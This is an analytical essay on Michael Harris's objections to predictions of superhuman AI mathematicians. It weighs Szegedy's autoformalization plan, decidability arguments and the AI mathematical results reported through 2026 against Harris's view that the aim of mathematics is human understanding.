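# Michael Harris's case against predictions of superhuman AI mathematicians

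## The forecasts and the mathematician who disputes them

Michael Harris is a number theorist at Columbia University and the author of *Mathematics without Apologies*, a book about mathematics as a vocation. Since 2021 he has written Silicon Reckoner, a newsletter on the mechanization of mathematics, his term for having machines check or discover mathematics. In it he often answers people who expect machines to overtake human mathematicians soon. One of them is Christian Szegedy, who in 2019, as a computer scientist at Google, predicted a "super-human" AI mathematician within about ten years. Harris and the forecasters often argue at once about whether machines will prove hard theorems, whether proving them would amount to doing mathematics, and who gains from predicting that they will.

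In *Replies to my fan mail*, written in early 2022 for critics on an online forum, Harris explained why he had started his newsletter, *Silicon Reckoner*. His first reason was to keep in practice as a writer by producing about 3,000 words every two weeks. He also wanted to combat a caricature of mathematics that he finds among humanities scholars, and to put mechanization in its social and historical setting. He launched the newsletter sooner because of a quarrel with the science magazine *Quanta*. He says he agreed to let the magazine quote him on condition that it print a sentence saying that pure mathematicians value a kind of understanding that the logic of the market does not measure. *Quanta* cut the sentence and later rejected a column he had built around it. Harris uses "understanding" to mean people grasping why something is true in a form they can share, and he considers it the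 aim of mathematics. He has conceded that he had no right to speak for all mathematicians in that sentence. He says that computer-checked proof bores him rather than frightens him.

### What Szegedy predicted

Szegedy's forecast goes back to a July 2019 draft of *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2019). He wrote there that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning "in the next decade", and that the best chance of getting there was to create a super-human mathematician first. He reasoned that anything people can specify precisely counts as mathematics, so a system that could learn any branch of it could probably learn any science that someone had first formalized.

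The draft contains no target year. Harris uses 2029, ten years after July 2019, in a June 2026 essay in Boston Review, and Szegedy has confirmed that date. In a footnote to Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, from December 2024, Harris quotes an undated remark by Szegedy that his target "used to be ~2029". Szegedy had by then moved it to 2026, and thought even 2025 possible, though "a stretch". Harris adds that Szegedy also seems to have predicted, perhaps as a joke, a 2024 solution of the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures that includes much of Harris's own field.

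It is less clear what Szegedy expected by that date. In the draft's conclusions he says that the coming decade would bring a "human level mathematical reasoning engine", which "could lead" to human or super-human artificial mathematicians. Read strictly, this predicts human-level reasoning within the decade and treats superhuman ability as a possible later development. The later remark about 2026 does not make this distinction.

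The draft also does not define "super-human". The closest thing to a standard is Szegedy's question in the introduction of whether an AI will ever learn to reason as well as the best humans in most established domains of mathematics. He notes that most experts know only a handful of areas thoroughly, so a machine that met this standard would already exceed any single person in breadth. But the standard covers only reasoning. Szegedy expected human mathematicians to move from "puzzle solving" to posing interesting questions and giving the system general direction, and he did not say whether a machine must also be better at that.

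### Formal proofs and the software that checks them

Szegedy's confidence rested on the technology of formal proof. An ordinary published proof mixes prose with formulas and omits whatever an expert can fill in, while a formal proof includes every step. In *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, the slides of a talk, Harris (2021) describes a formal proof as a sequence of formulas in a symbolic language, each either an axiom or the result of applying a fixed rule of deduction to earlier formulas. The last formula is the theorem. Because every step follows by rule, a computer can check the proof without understanding its subject.

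A proof assistant is software that checks formal proofs. Its users seldom write out every elementary step. They write commands called tactics, which the program expands into long chains of steps, and a small fixed core called the kernel checks each one. Users can add any software outside the kernel, even if it is unreliable, without endangering the result, because nothing counts as proved until the kernel has checked it. This appeals to AI developers because a system whose guesses are usually wrong can still produce correct theorems if it keeps only the guesses the kernel accepts.

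Lean is the proof assistant mathematicians use most. Leonardo de Moura designed it to verify software, and mathematicians then built a large shared library for it, mathlib. Tudor Achim, a founder of the AI company Harmonic, explains how Lean works in the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About...*. A theorem in Lean is written as a function, a piece of code that takes inputs and returns an output. The types of the inputs represent the theorem's assumptions, and the type of the output represents its conclusion. To prove that the square of an even number is even, one writes a function that turns any evidence that *n* is even into evidence that *n*² is even, and the theorem is proved if the code compiles.

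Formalizing proofs by hand takes a lot of labour. Thomas Hales launched a project in 2003 to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The project took eleven years and, by Szegedy's estimate, more than twenty person-years of work. Szegedy concluded that people would not formalize much of mathematics by hand in the coming decades, and proposed autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into formal proofs. In the published version of his paper, *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he adds that the system should ideally teach itself from unlabelled text, with as little human help as possible.

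### How the loop was supposed to work

Szegedy's model of success was AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. He saw that the method would have to change for mathematics. A game almost always ends with a winner, so the program learns something from every game, but it would learn very little from a failed attempt at a proof. Playing against an opponent of equal strength also keeps the difficulty right, and mathematics has no opponent. The biggest problem is that nobody knows how to write down what makes a theorem interesting, so a machine left to explore alone might pile up true statements in what Szegedy called "alien mathematics", which people could neither use nor evaluate. Translating human mathematics solves that problem because the existing literature records what people have found worth proving.

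In the loop's simplest form, a translation model takes a statement from a paper and writes several candidate formal versions. A prover, the part of the system that searches for proofs, tries to prove or refute each one. The proof assistant checks the attempts, and the result serves as the reward. Successful proofs become training examples for the prover, and candidates that turn out to be true but not trivial become training examples for the translator. As the prover improves, it can fill larger gaps in human-written arguments, while a better translator gives it more statements to prove. The system then repeats the process on more of the literature, without needing a human to check its work.

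Szegedy thought this simple version would probably fail. The first translator might be too weak to start the loop, or the system might master one area of mathematics and never move on to another. Errors might also go unnoticed, because a proof assistant can certify that a formal statement is true but not that it means what the human author meant. A mistranslation that happened to be true would go back into the training data and make the next translations worse.

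Szegedy's remedy was to match each page with a formal theorem instead of writing out a translation directly. One neural network would turn the image of a page *p* into a list of numbers, *a*(*p*). Another would turn any formal statement *s* into a list of the same length, *e*(*s*), so that statements with related meanings got similar lists. Training would push *a*(*p*) towards *e*(*t*), where *t* is a correct formal version of the page. A third network would apply rules of deduction to theorems the system had already proved and search for a new theorem *s* whose list was close to *a*(*p*). Any theorem it found would be true, because the rules derive only true statements from true ones. If a match was close and non-trivial, the page and theorem would be added to the training data as a pair. Szegedy admitted that deciding which matches were genuine was still one of the weakest points of the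 plan. He offered only rules of thumb, such as discarding a statement that the prover could establish without any of the results the paper relied on.

The evidence he had at the time was modest. In his slides for a July 2020 conference, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, Szegedy (2020) reported on DeepHOL, a Google prover that worked on a library of theorems people had already formalized. It proved 50% of the theorems when trained to imitate human proofs, 56% when trained by trial and error without any human proofs, and 60% when trained with a combination of the two methods. So a prover could learn from the checker's results alone, which the loop requires. But these were known theorems, and Szegedy had conceded a year earlier that most proofs found this way were short.

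Wu, Jiang and colleagues, including Szegedy, first demonstrated part of the full loop in 2022. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, they found that large language models translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into formal statements, and that training on such translations improved a prover. The models translated the text directly into formal statements, an approach Szegedy had judged in 2019 to be brittle and unlikely to work. His engineering plan poorly predicted how translation would succeed, but the results gave some support to his general idea that translation and proof could improve each other.

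Harmonic, which Achim founded with Vlad Tenev to build "mathematical superintelligence", uses the same kind of reward. Achim acknowledges that Lean checks whether an answer is correct but gives no sign of whether the system is getting closer to one. He also thinks mathematics has an advantage over games, because a program that plays itself eventually reaches the best possible strategy and stops improving, while mathematics always has harder problems.

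### The other forecasts Harris answers

Harris begins the Boston Review essay with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who predicted in the late 1950s that computers would match people at mathematics, chess, music and psychotherapy within a decade. Computers reached the chess milestone only in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The epigraph of Harris's 2021 talk is a recollection by the mathematician Reuben Hersh, who wrote in 2016 that Paul Cohen, a Fields medallist, had "enraged" him forty years before by predicting, without giving a date, that computers would replace mathematicians.

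Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, has held since 1999 that something similar is very likely, though the prospect does not make him "feel particularly happy". In his version, people would still have the job of learning to use theorem-proving machines well and finding interesting applications for them. Harris acknowledges this in a footnote to Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, from the summer of 2026, but says that for his purposes Gowers's version is the same as "mathematics without mathematicians", Harris's phrase for the future he attributes to the AI industry.

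Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to get mathematicians using Lean, told an audience at Microsoft in 2019 that such software was "part of the inevitable future of mathematics". That claim was about tools, but Harris also took the phrase "beat humans" from the talk, and has been asking ever since what it could mean. When an AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, appeared in July 2026, Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that it showed that language models had the potential to eventually reach Szegedy's "supermathematician".

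On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Harmonic's founders were optimistic that AI would solve major open problems within five to ten years, possibly including some of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Tenev thought AI should be able to settle the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, or prove it undecidable. He and Achim expected people to keep choosing the problems and interpreting the answers.

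The forecasts by Gowers, Szegedy and the founders of Harmonic all still include a role for humans, so Harris's phrase does not literally describe any of them. He uses it anyway because, as he argued in the 2021 talk, he sees no meaningful barrier between predicting that computers will beat humans at mathematics and predicting that they will replace humans altogether. That is a philosophical claim about what mathematics is for, and a reader who rejects it can accept Gowers's forecast without accepting Harris's description of it.

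### The reply of December 2024

Harris offers less argument against Szegedy, his best-known target, than against anyone else. Terence Tao, perhaps the most celebrated living mathematician, had written an article on how computers could assist with proofs. Szegedy commented online that Tao was forward-looking for a mathematician but seemed out of touch with what was coming. Harris replied in Silicon Reckoner that Szegedy's timeline "may be dismissed as the ravings of a megalomaniac". He then corrected himself, saying that the megalomania only reflected that of Szegedy's employer. Szegedy had by then left Google for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

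This ridicule gives no reason to think that 2026 or 2029 was too early, and an employer's vanity has no bearing on whether the loop of translation and proof would work. Harris's arguments are scattered across his other writing. In a 2021 Silicon Reckoner post, *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, in which he also challenges Szegedy by name, he asks which humans should set the human level. If the standard is a Fields medallist, he points out, nearly all human mathematicians fall short of it too.

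## Does success at games and problems show that mathematics is next?

### The argument from Go

In his Boston Review essay, Harris sets out an argument that he says mathematicians have been passing around "with increasing urgency": people said an AI could never solve Go; AlphaZero solved Go; Go is a game; mathematics is also a game; therefore AI will "solve" mathematics. The claim that mathematics is a game plays on a remark by the Abel Prize winner Pierre Deligne, who chose his career when he learned that one could earn a living by playing. Harris calls that claim dubious, but his main objection is to the argument's logic.

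To bring the flaw out, he rewrites the argument in symbols. Let *T* be the people who doubted, AI the set of AI systems, Γ the set of games, *G* Go and *M* mathematics. The argument then runs:

1. Every *t* in *T* said that no α in AI solves *G*.
2. α₀ is in AI, and α₀ solves *G*.
3. *G* is in Γ.
4. *M* is in Γ.
5. Therefore some β in AI solves *M*.

The letters in a formal system have no meaning, so *M* could stand for "monkey" or "Manitoba". Harris points out that the pattern of the argument is invalid, because no line states that whatever is true of one member of Γ is true of the rest. The argument needs a premise something like "if some AI solves one member of Γ, then for every other member there is an AI that solves it". The conclusion would then follow, but the added premise would be the whole argument, and the first line would contribute nothing. The conclusion also contains no date,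 so even the repaired version does not support the date 2029.

All this is correct, but it does little to weaken the forecasts, which were not offered as deductions. Harris remarks that extrapolation is not a valid move in the formal system, but that applies to every forecast, including the doubt he encourages by opening the essay with Newell and Simon's missed deadlines. The strength of an extrapolation depends on the evidence. Szegedy did not need the fourth line either. His 2019 draft listed ways in which mathematics differs from a game and proposed a training method to get around them, so an opponent would have to show that the method would fail or that progress would stall.

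Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made an objection of this more useful kind in 2025. AI systems had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, a year after reaching silver. In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought the obstacles included long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data, but allowed that some of them might soon disappear. Unlike Harris's formalization, this objection shows a reader where the trend might break and what to watch for.

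### A limit on what any machine can prove

Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo, philosophers who work on logic and computation, offer a deeper reason to think that mathematics is unlike Go. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, a guest post that Harris published in 2025, they argue from theorems about what computers cannot do. They take discovering proofs to be a central goal of mathematics, and they measure its difficulty by how hard it is to determine, for every possible statement, whether it can be proved from a given list of axioms. This general problem is extremely hard for a wide range of theories. Dean and Naibo conclude that no advance in computing, including AI, will change the fact that settling significant open questions is inherently difficult.

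The best-known result behind this dates from 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from a given set of axioms. A finite list of axioms is enough to formalize all of contemporary mathematics, so the result applies to mathematics as a whole.

If we ask only for proofs of up to *n* symbols, a computer can in principle check every string up to that length. But an alphabet of ten symbols gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A method that was always fast would prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and most computer scientists believe this is false. Dean and Naibo give an example where the difficulty has been proven. Presburger arithmetic is the theory of the whole numbers with addition but without multiplication,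 and an algorithm can decide every statement in it. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in the 1970s that the running time of any such algorithm on the hardest statements grows faster than exponentially with their length.

Dean and Naibo argue that the provability problem differs from Go and protein folding because it is universal for its class, which means that a program that solved it in general would also solve every other problem in the class, including some that nobody can solve. They presume that this is not true of the tasks AI has mastered. But Go does not fit this presumption well. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that, when the board can be any size and under a common version of the rules, working out who wins from a given position takes exponential time in the worst case, and that this problem is also universal for its class. AlphaZero still plays better than any human on the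 standard board, because it only has to outplay people in the positions that actually arise.

The same reply applies to mathematics. People have no general method for deciding what is provable and have never needed one. They pick problems that connect with what they already know and that they have some hope of settling, and a theorem about the worst-case statements in a theory gives little information about such problems. Dean and Naibo's conclusion is also weaker than Harris would need. A superhuman AI mathematician only has to be much better than people at open questions, and those questions could still be inherently difficult for everyone, including machines.

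Dean and Naibo partly anticipate this. They grant that mathematicians face particular statements in practice, and that enough successes on those could make the argument look obsolete, but in 2025 they saw little sign of that happening. They observed that the successes so far had mostly come from variants of brute-force search, applied to statements that there is a number *n* with some property a computer can easily check. If such a statement is true, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually prove it. One of their examples is a 2016 result by Marijn Heule and colleagues, which showed that any colouring of the whole numbers with two colours must include a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, that is all one colour. The computer proved this by finding an *n* for which every colouring of the numbers from 1 to *n* includes such a triple. Most famous open questions have a different form. Goldbach's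 conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, concerns infinitely many numbers, so no search through cases could confirm it. Dean and Naibo knew of no significant open question of that form that a machine had settled.

### What the machines solved in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American illustrated the problem with nine dots, which give eight such pairs in a row and twelve in a three-by-three grid. Erdős guessed that a grid with much finer spacing is essentially the best arrangement, in which case the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model's proof showed that it can grow distinctly faster. Alon, Bloom and colleagues,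 mathematicians who wrote a simplified version of the proof, state that for some fixed ε greater than zero, there are ever larger sets of *n* points with at least *n*¹⁺ᵋ unit distances.

This counterexample does not fit the pattern Dean and Naibo described. Erdős's guess concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit, so no single arrangement of points could refute it, and a computer could not have found the answer by trying arrangements one by one. The model needed a construction that works for infinitely many sizes and a proof that it does.

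Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* quotes two mathematicians to whom OpenAI had given early access. Gowers called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics", and Litt said it was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. Harris wrote in Boston Review that the result was arguably of less intrinsic interest than a theorem in algebraic geometry that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, had proved in March. He attributed the excitement to Erdős's name, which he compared to a brand, and to OpenAI's publicity ahead of a planned stock market flotation. He may be right about the publicity, but AI had proved both theorems within three months of each other, so ranking the less famous one higher strengthens the case for machine progress.

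Until the summer, it was reasonable to suspect that AI was good at only one kind of problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come on questions Erdős had posed. Then on 6 October OpenAI released 372 papers on open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of them solve their problem completely and another 27% settle special cases. Only 78 (21%) are counterexamples. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement, which is the kind of work Dean and Naibo thought furthest from what machines could do. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which can be restated as a claim about every whole number, the same logical form as Goldbach's conjecture.

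By Dean and Naibo's own test, their argument no longer gives much guidance about the problems mathematicians care about. The theorems it rests on still hold, and the October figures fit its conclusion in one respect: open questions remain hard, even for machines that solve far more of them in a season than people do. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and more than nine in ten produced no paper.

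Leech and colleagues report that the October papers include apparent solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rated highest in all of mathematics. Such a rating is only a rough guide to importance. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) writes that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026, and that this is unprecedented in the history of science. The closest parallel djbinder finds is Go, but a theorem stays proved once someone or something has proved it, whereas Go professionals can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become.

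### Where AI still struggled

Progress on elliptic curves was more mixed. An elliptic curve is given by a cubic equation in two variables, and its rank is roughly the number of independent rational solutions needed to generate all the others. In 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29, the first improvement on the record in eighteen years. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* posed the task of finding a curve of rank at least 30, in the hope that an AI could succeed only through "a useful new idea".

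Claude, Anthropic's model, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, reached rank 30 and then, in August 2026, rank 31. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, reported that the model had taken days to beat a record that had taken mathematicians years. It was less clear that the model had contributed a new idea. In October theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, quoted Alvaro Lozano-Robledo, who studies these curves. He complained that someone had had to reverse-engineer Claude's examples to discover that they exploited earlier work by Elkies and Klagsbrun. Two days later the record was broken again. Andrej Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) credits the new curve to Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li and lists its 32 independent points.

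If Lozano-Robledo is right, AI extended a human method very quickly, and the specialists who had developed the method soon regained the record. One contest cannot show that AI lacks new ideas in general. OpenAI's model drew on Roman Sauer's work to solve two very different problems in the October release, and Sauer called those solutions "deeply creative".

### How Harris's own expectations fared

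Harris has made few predictions, and they are about mathematicians more than machines. In a 2022 Silicon Reckoner post answering his critics, he wrote that formalization and "the promised AI future" were of marginal interest to mathematicians and likely to remain so. But he added that enormous resources from the technology industry might change who becomes a mathematician, "and then all bets are off".

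Harris still expected little from greater computing resources in February 2026, when he wrote in Silicon Reckoner's *No Unicorns* that the trillion dollars of planned spending on infrastructure was "likely to leave research mathematics indifferent". This was partly a response to an interviewer who had asked why mathematicians were not all rushing to the big AI companies, where the computing power is. Harris suggested that some were convinced, by a version of Dean and Naibo's argument, that no amount of computing power matters for the problems that interest them. He also described a project by Thomas Lanard and Alberto Mínguez, who had used machine learning to find an algorithm in representation theory, a branch of algebra. They needed a laptop and fewer than 100 lines of code to build and train their neural network.

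The example supports Harris's claim that mathematicians can benefit from AI without the industry's help, but not his prediction of indifference, which failed within the year. Two days after the October release, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) was collecting responses from mathematicians. Sauer wrote that he was "stunned", and Tim Santens expected mathematical research to undergo "a massive transformation". Others were angry. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI for the release, saying that mathematicians had not asked for the work. According to Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation*, when students at Caltech planned a contest in which teams would use AI on open problems, about 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it and another 2,000 people applied to compete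 or judge.

Harris might answer that he was writing about the content of research rather than the mood of researchers. His case is helped by the October release, in which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing on average, which a university could afford. But that estimate covers only the cost of running an existing model. Training one takes the kind of infrastructure whose effect on mathematics he had discounted.

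Harris's prediction about his own essay was more accurate. In June 2026 he wrote in Boston Review that the essay would "quickly fall out of date" and that every month would bring more announcements like the ones he had listed. He also described an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came five months later, as the point of no return in the industry's fantasies and in many mathematicians' nightmares.

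The same month, Harris mocked forecasting altogether in Silicon Reckoner's *Two modest proposals*. He criticized mathematicians for offering the media "the rankest speculation" about the effects of AI over 2, 5 or 15 years, "saying everything and its opposite". He satirically proposed making an AI avatar of the algebraic geometer Alexander Grothendieck the single official voice of mathematics, and included a sample statement written by the chatbot DeepSeek. The criticism is fair in that contradictory forecasts cannot all be right, but some may be, and students deciding whether to train as mathematicians have to act on one guess or another.

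Litt, by contrast, dealt with the uncertainty by making a bet. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own and at a cost comparable to human experts, papers as good as the best few of 2025. He gave odds of three to one, which makes sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning. He was still cautious in the Epoch AI interview that Harris mentioned in February 2026. He said that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as the easier Olympiad problems, and that the gain to research was perhaps a percent or two. He thought the main obstacle was that models could not do any task that takes a person six months. If they began to manage software projects on that scale, he would not be surprised to see them do good mathematical research too. That same month, Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt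 on AI and Math* (2026) quoted him as saying that he now expected to lose the bet. He had committed himself to a claim that evidence could count against, and so he changed his mind before the unit distance result.

### How close Szegedy came

Szegedy named several dates, and whether he was right depends on what a superhuman mathematician has to be better at. On a narrow reading, it has to be better than people at solving open problems that have already been stated. djbinder uses the word in this sense and thinks AI has recently reached that level. If so, Szegedy's revised date of 2026 was correct and his original date of 2029 was three years too late. Only 2025, which he had called a stretch, was too early, since AI's most prominent achievement that year was a gold medal in a contest for teenagers. The elliptic curves give reason to doubt that even this narrow claim holds for every problem.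 But in his draft Szegedy wrote only of matching the best humans in *most* established areas, and the spread of the October results makes it plausible that AI now does.

Szegedy was right about the date, but that does not show he was right about the method. He expected machines to get there by translating the literature into formal proofs and learning from what the checker accepted. Only 42% of the October papers came with a complete formal proof in Lean, though formal proofs may have played a part in training the model.

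In the broad sense, a superhuman mathematician would also have to be better than humans at deciding which questions are worth asking and at building the theories needed to answer them. The results of 2026 are weak evidence of this ability, because nearly all of them answer questions that people had posed. Less than a month of the year remains, and none of these results shows that Szegedy's prediction has come true in the broad sense by his revised date. His original date is still three years away. It is unclear whether he predicted this much, because in his draft he left the choice of interesting questions to human mathematicians.

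## What it would mean to beat human mathematicians

Harris's central objection is that people who predict machines will beat human mathematicians treat mathematics as the production of correct proofs. He holds that the aim of mathematics is human understanding, and that proofs are one means to it. He concludes that a machine that produces more proofs than people do, or harder ones, is not necessarily better at mathematics.

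Harris's conclusion follows from his premises, but a machine could still do better than human mathematicians if its work left people understanding more. His description of the forecasters is roughly fair, since Szegedy's draft set a standard for reasoning but none for explaining. The dispute is mostly about whether understanding is the aim of mathematics.

In Boston Review, Harris supports this premise with what mathematicians say about their work. The Fields medallist William Thurston wrote that what mathematicians accomplish is to advance human understanding of mathematics. The word "understand" appears in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals that Harris's department sent to the National Science Foundation in 2026. To explain what mathematicians are looking for, Harris uses Gowers's "no-coincidence principle", the principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics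 has a reason. A hidden pattern in the prime numbers would need a reason, and Harris adds that the lack of a pattern needs one too.

This shows that mathematicians value understanding, but not that they value nothing else. Harris also quotes the number theorist Barry Mazur, who says that people do mathematics either for pure understanding or to apply their findings to real-life questions. *Math after AI* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that Archimedes, Newton and Gauss were deeply interested in applications. It argues that anyone who shares that interest cannot forgo discoveries made with AI. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) lists several aims, including understanding, new truths, beauty and the training of students, and thinks mathematicians have long used some of them as proxies for others. That caused little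 trouble while only people who had learned to think like mathematicians could prove important theorems. Now that machines can prove them too, mathematicians have to decide which of these aims they care about most.

### What proofs are for

Harris worked out much of this in his January 2021 talk, where he took up Buzzard's phrase "beat humans". People already said that AI beat humans at chess, go and identifying tumours. Harris asked what it would mean for a machine to beat humans at convincing, explaining or conversation, and whether anyone could separate those activities from mathematics.

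Harris took a list of the roles of proof from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes. A proof verifies that a theorem is true, and it may also explain why. It can introduce techniques that people use elsewhere, or fit scattered results into one theory. It also has to convince other people. Harris complained that philosophers worry mostly about whether a proof is valid, which is almost always routine for mathematicians. He thought mathematicians care more about a proof's beauty, the understanding it gives and the work it inspires, and that proof-checking software was unlikely to help with these.

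Mathematicians who use the software disagree. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University, who teaches formalization to undergraduates, has argued that translating a proof for a proof assistant reveals how much "invisible mathematics" the version on paper obscures. Buzzard gives the example of proving that the derivative of sine is cosine. Lean rejects the intuitive argument from a picture of triangles, and he thinks this helps students learn what a proof is. Harris replied that for most of the eighteenth century the triangles probably *were* the proof, and that anyone who calls the later version better has to explain why. His demand is fair, but a student who finds a gap in an argument has learned something about that argument. Formalization can therefore add to understanding, at least when a person does the formalizing.

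In the talk, Harris also said that he sees the goal of mathematics as converting rigorous proofs into heuristics, which are informal ideas about what should work and why. Mathematicians then use these heuristics to find new rigorous proofs. His example is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Harris says that if ten specialists wrote out the proof as a sequence of logical deductions, they would produce ten different versions. Each version would leave out some details, and each specialist would be right to call the result Wiles's proof. The versions therefore share an idea of how the argument works rather than one particular string of formulas, and number theorists have since used that idea on problems Wiles did not treat.

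The example shows why counting formal proofs is a poor way to measure mathematical progress, but it does not show that machines can't contribute to it. On Harris's account, heuristics depend on rigorous proofs, and people can learn from a proof whether a person or a machine found it. A system that learns from old proofs how to find new ones also seems to have something like heuristics.

Machines had made less progress with systematizing. The research group Epoch AI describes a collection of unsolved problems, sorted by significance, in *About FrontierMath*. It noted there in mid-2026 that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques, and that developing a new theory from scratch would be a significant step forward.

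### Proofs that made nobody wiser

Long before language models, mathematicians argued about whether a proof should give people understanding. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two regions with a common border match. Their proof took four years of work with a computer and 1,200 hours of computing time. Harris writes that no one seriously doubted the arguments behind the calculations. The British mathematician Frank Bonsall objected instead that people could not gain their own understanding of a proof if part of it was "hidden away in a box". Harris likes the Moscow mathematician Yuri Manin's saying that a good proof is one that makes us wiser.

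Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture caused similar discomfort. It used a program of more than 100,000 lines, and the journal's referees gave up after years of trying to verify it. When his team finished the formal proof, Hales said the referees' opinion of the proof's correctness no longer mattered. Harris remarks that nobody claimed the formalization had made anyone wiser.

Both cases support his distinction between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why. They also show its limits, because mathematicians accepted both theorems as proved. Harris does not object to computers as such. He considers the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture their most consequential contribution to mathematics. Two number theorists formulated it in the early 1960s from evidence they had calculated on a machine with 5 kilobytes of memory, and others in their field have worked on it ever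 since.

Some machine proofs are less opaque than these two. *Collaboration With Our New Robot Overlords*, in CMS Notes, describes an AI proof from 2026 as similar to what a human might have found, and apparently quite readable to anyone with the background. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is even easier to check. The conjecture concerns maps that use *n* polynomials to send each point of *n*-dimensional complex space to a point in the same space. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then other polynomials can undo the map.

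The AI model Fable helped find a map in three dimensions that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians can confirm it by computing the map's Jacobian determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that it was extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The counterexample is small enough for mathematicians to study and try to explain, though verifying it does not show why it exists.

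### Harris's own benchmark

AI companies usually report progress on benchmarks, sets of problems for comparing systems. In 2025 Harris published his own benchmark in Silicon Reckoner, with two questions in April and the full list in July. *More thoughts on benchmarks*, published later that summer, contrasts his problems, which he thought might have intrinsic interest for mathematics, with those that some of his colleagues had been designing to industry specifications. He had set a deadline in 2026 and promised to replace any problem solved before then, though he thought an early solution unlikely. He also admitted that he had been thinking about a few of the problems himself.

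Harris thinks that solving problems is not the point of mathematics, so a list of problems to solve is an odd test for him to set. The list makes more sense as a demand that AI companies work on questions mathematicians care about, and the Riemann hypothesis is certainly one of those.

Harris draws a different lesson from First Proof, a set of ten problems that prominent mathematicians designed for AI in early 2026. Andrew Blumberg, one of those mathematicians, told him that mathematicians tend to believe a colleague wrote a proof in good faith, because colleagues have reputations to protect. Machines have no reputations to protect and can produce wrong proofs endlessly. Harris concludes that mathematical understanding depends on a shared culture. Formal proof removes the need for good faith, but people still have to work out what the proof means.

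### Can a machine be an author?

Harris's second objection is that a mathematician has to intend to be one. In Silicon Reckoner in August 2026, he asked why an autonomous AI would intend to be a mathematician rather than a TikTok influencer or a ballet dancer. He was answering Gowers and Hales, who had objected to a clause in the Leiden Declaration that reserves credit and responsibility for humans. Harris helped to write the declaration, which is a code of ethics for AI in mathematics.

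Gowers imagines an AI that reads the literature, solves many of the problems it finds there and translates its solutions into formal proofs, so that nobody seriously doubts them. A human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Gowers and Hales both consider an AI the legitimate author of the unit distance counterexample. OpenAI also holds that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI would misrepresent how the proof was produced.

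Harris answers that only something that intends to be an author can be one. He writes that if a gigantic pile of blocks fell and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author. On responsibility, he cites the Union Carbide gas leak at Bhopal, where courts spent decades on the question of who was to blame and nobody suggested blaming the tank.

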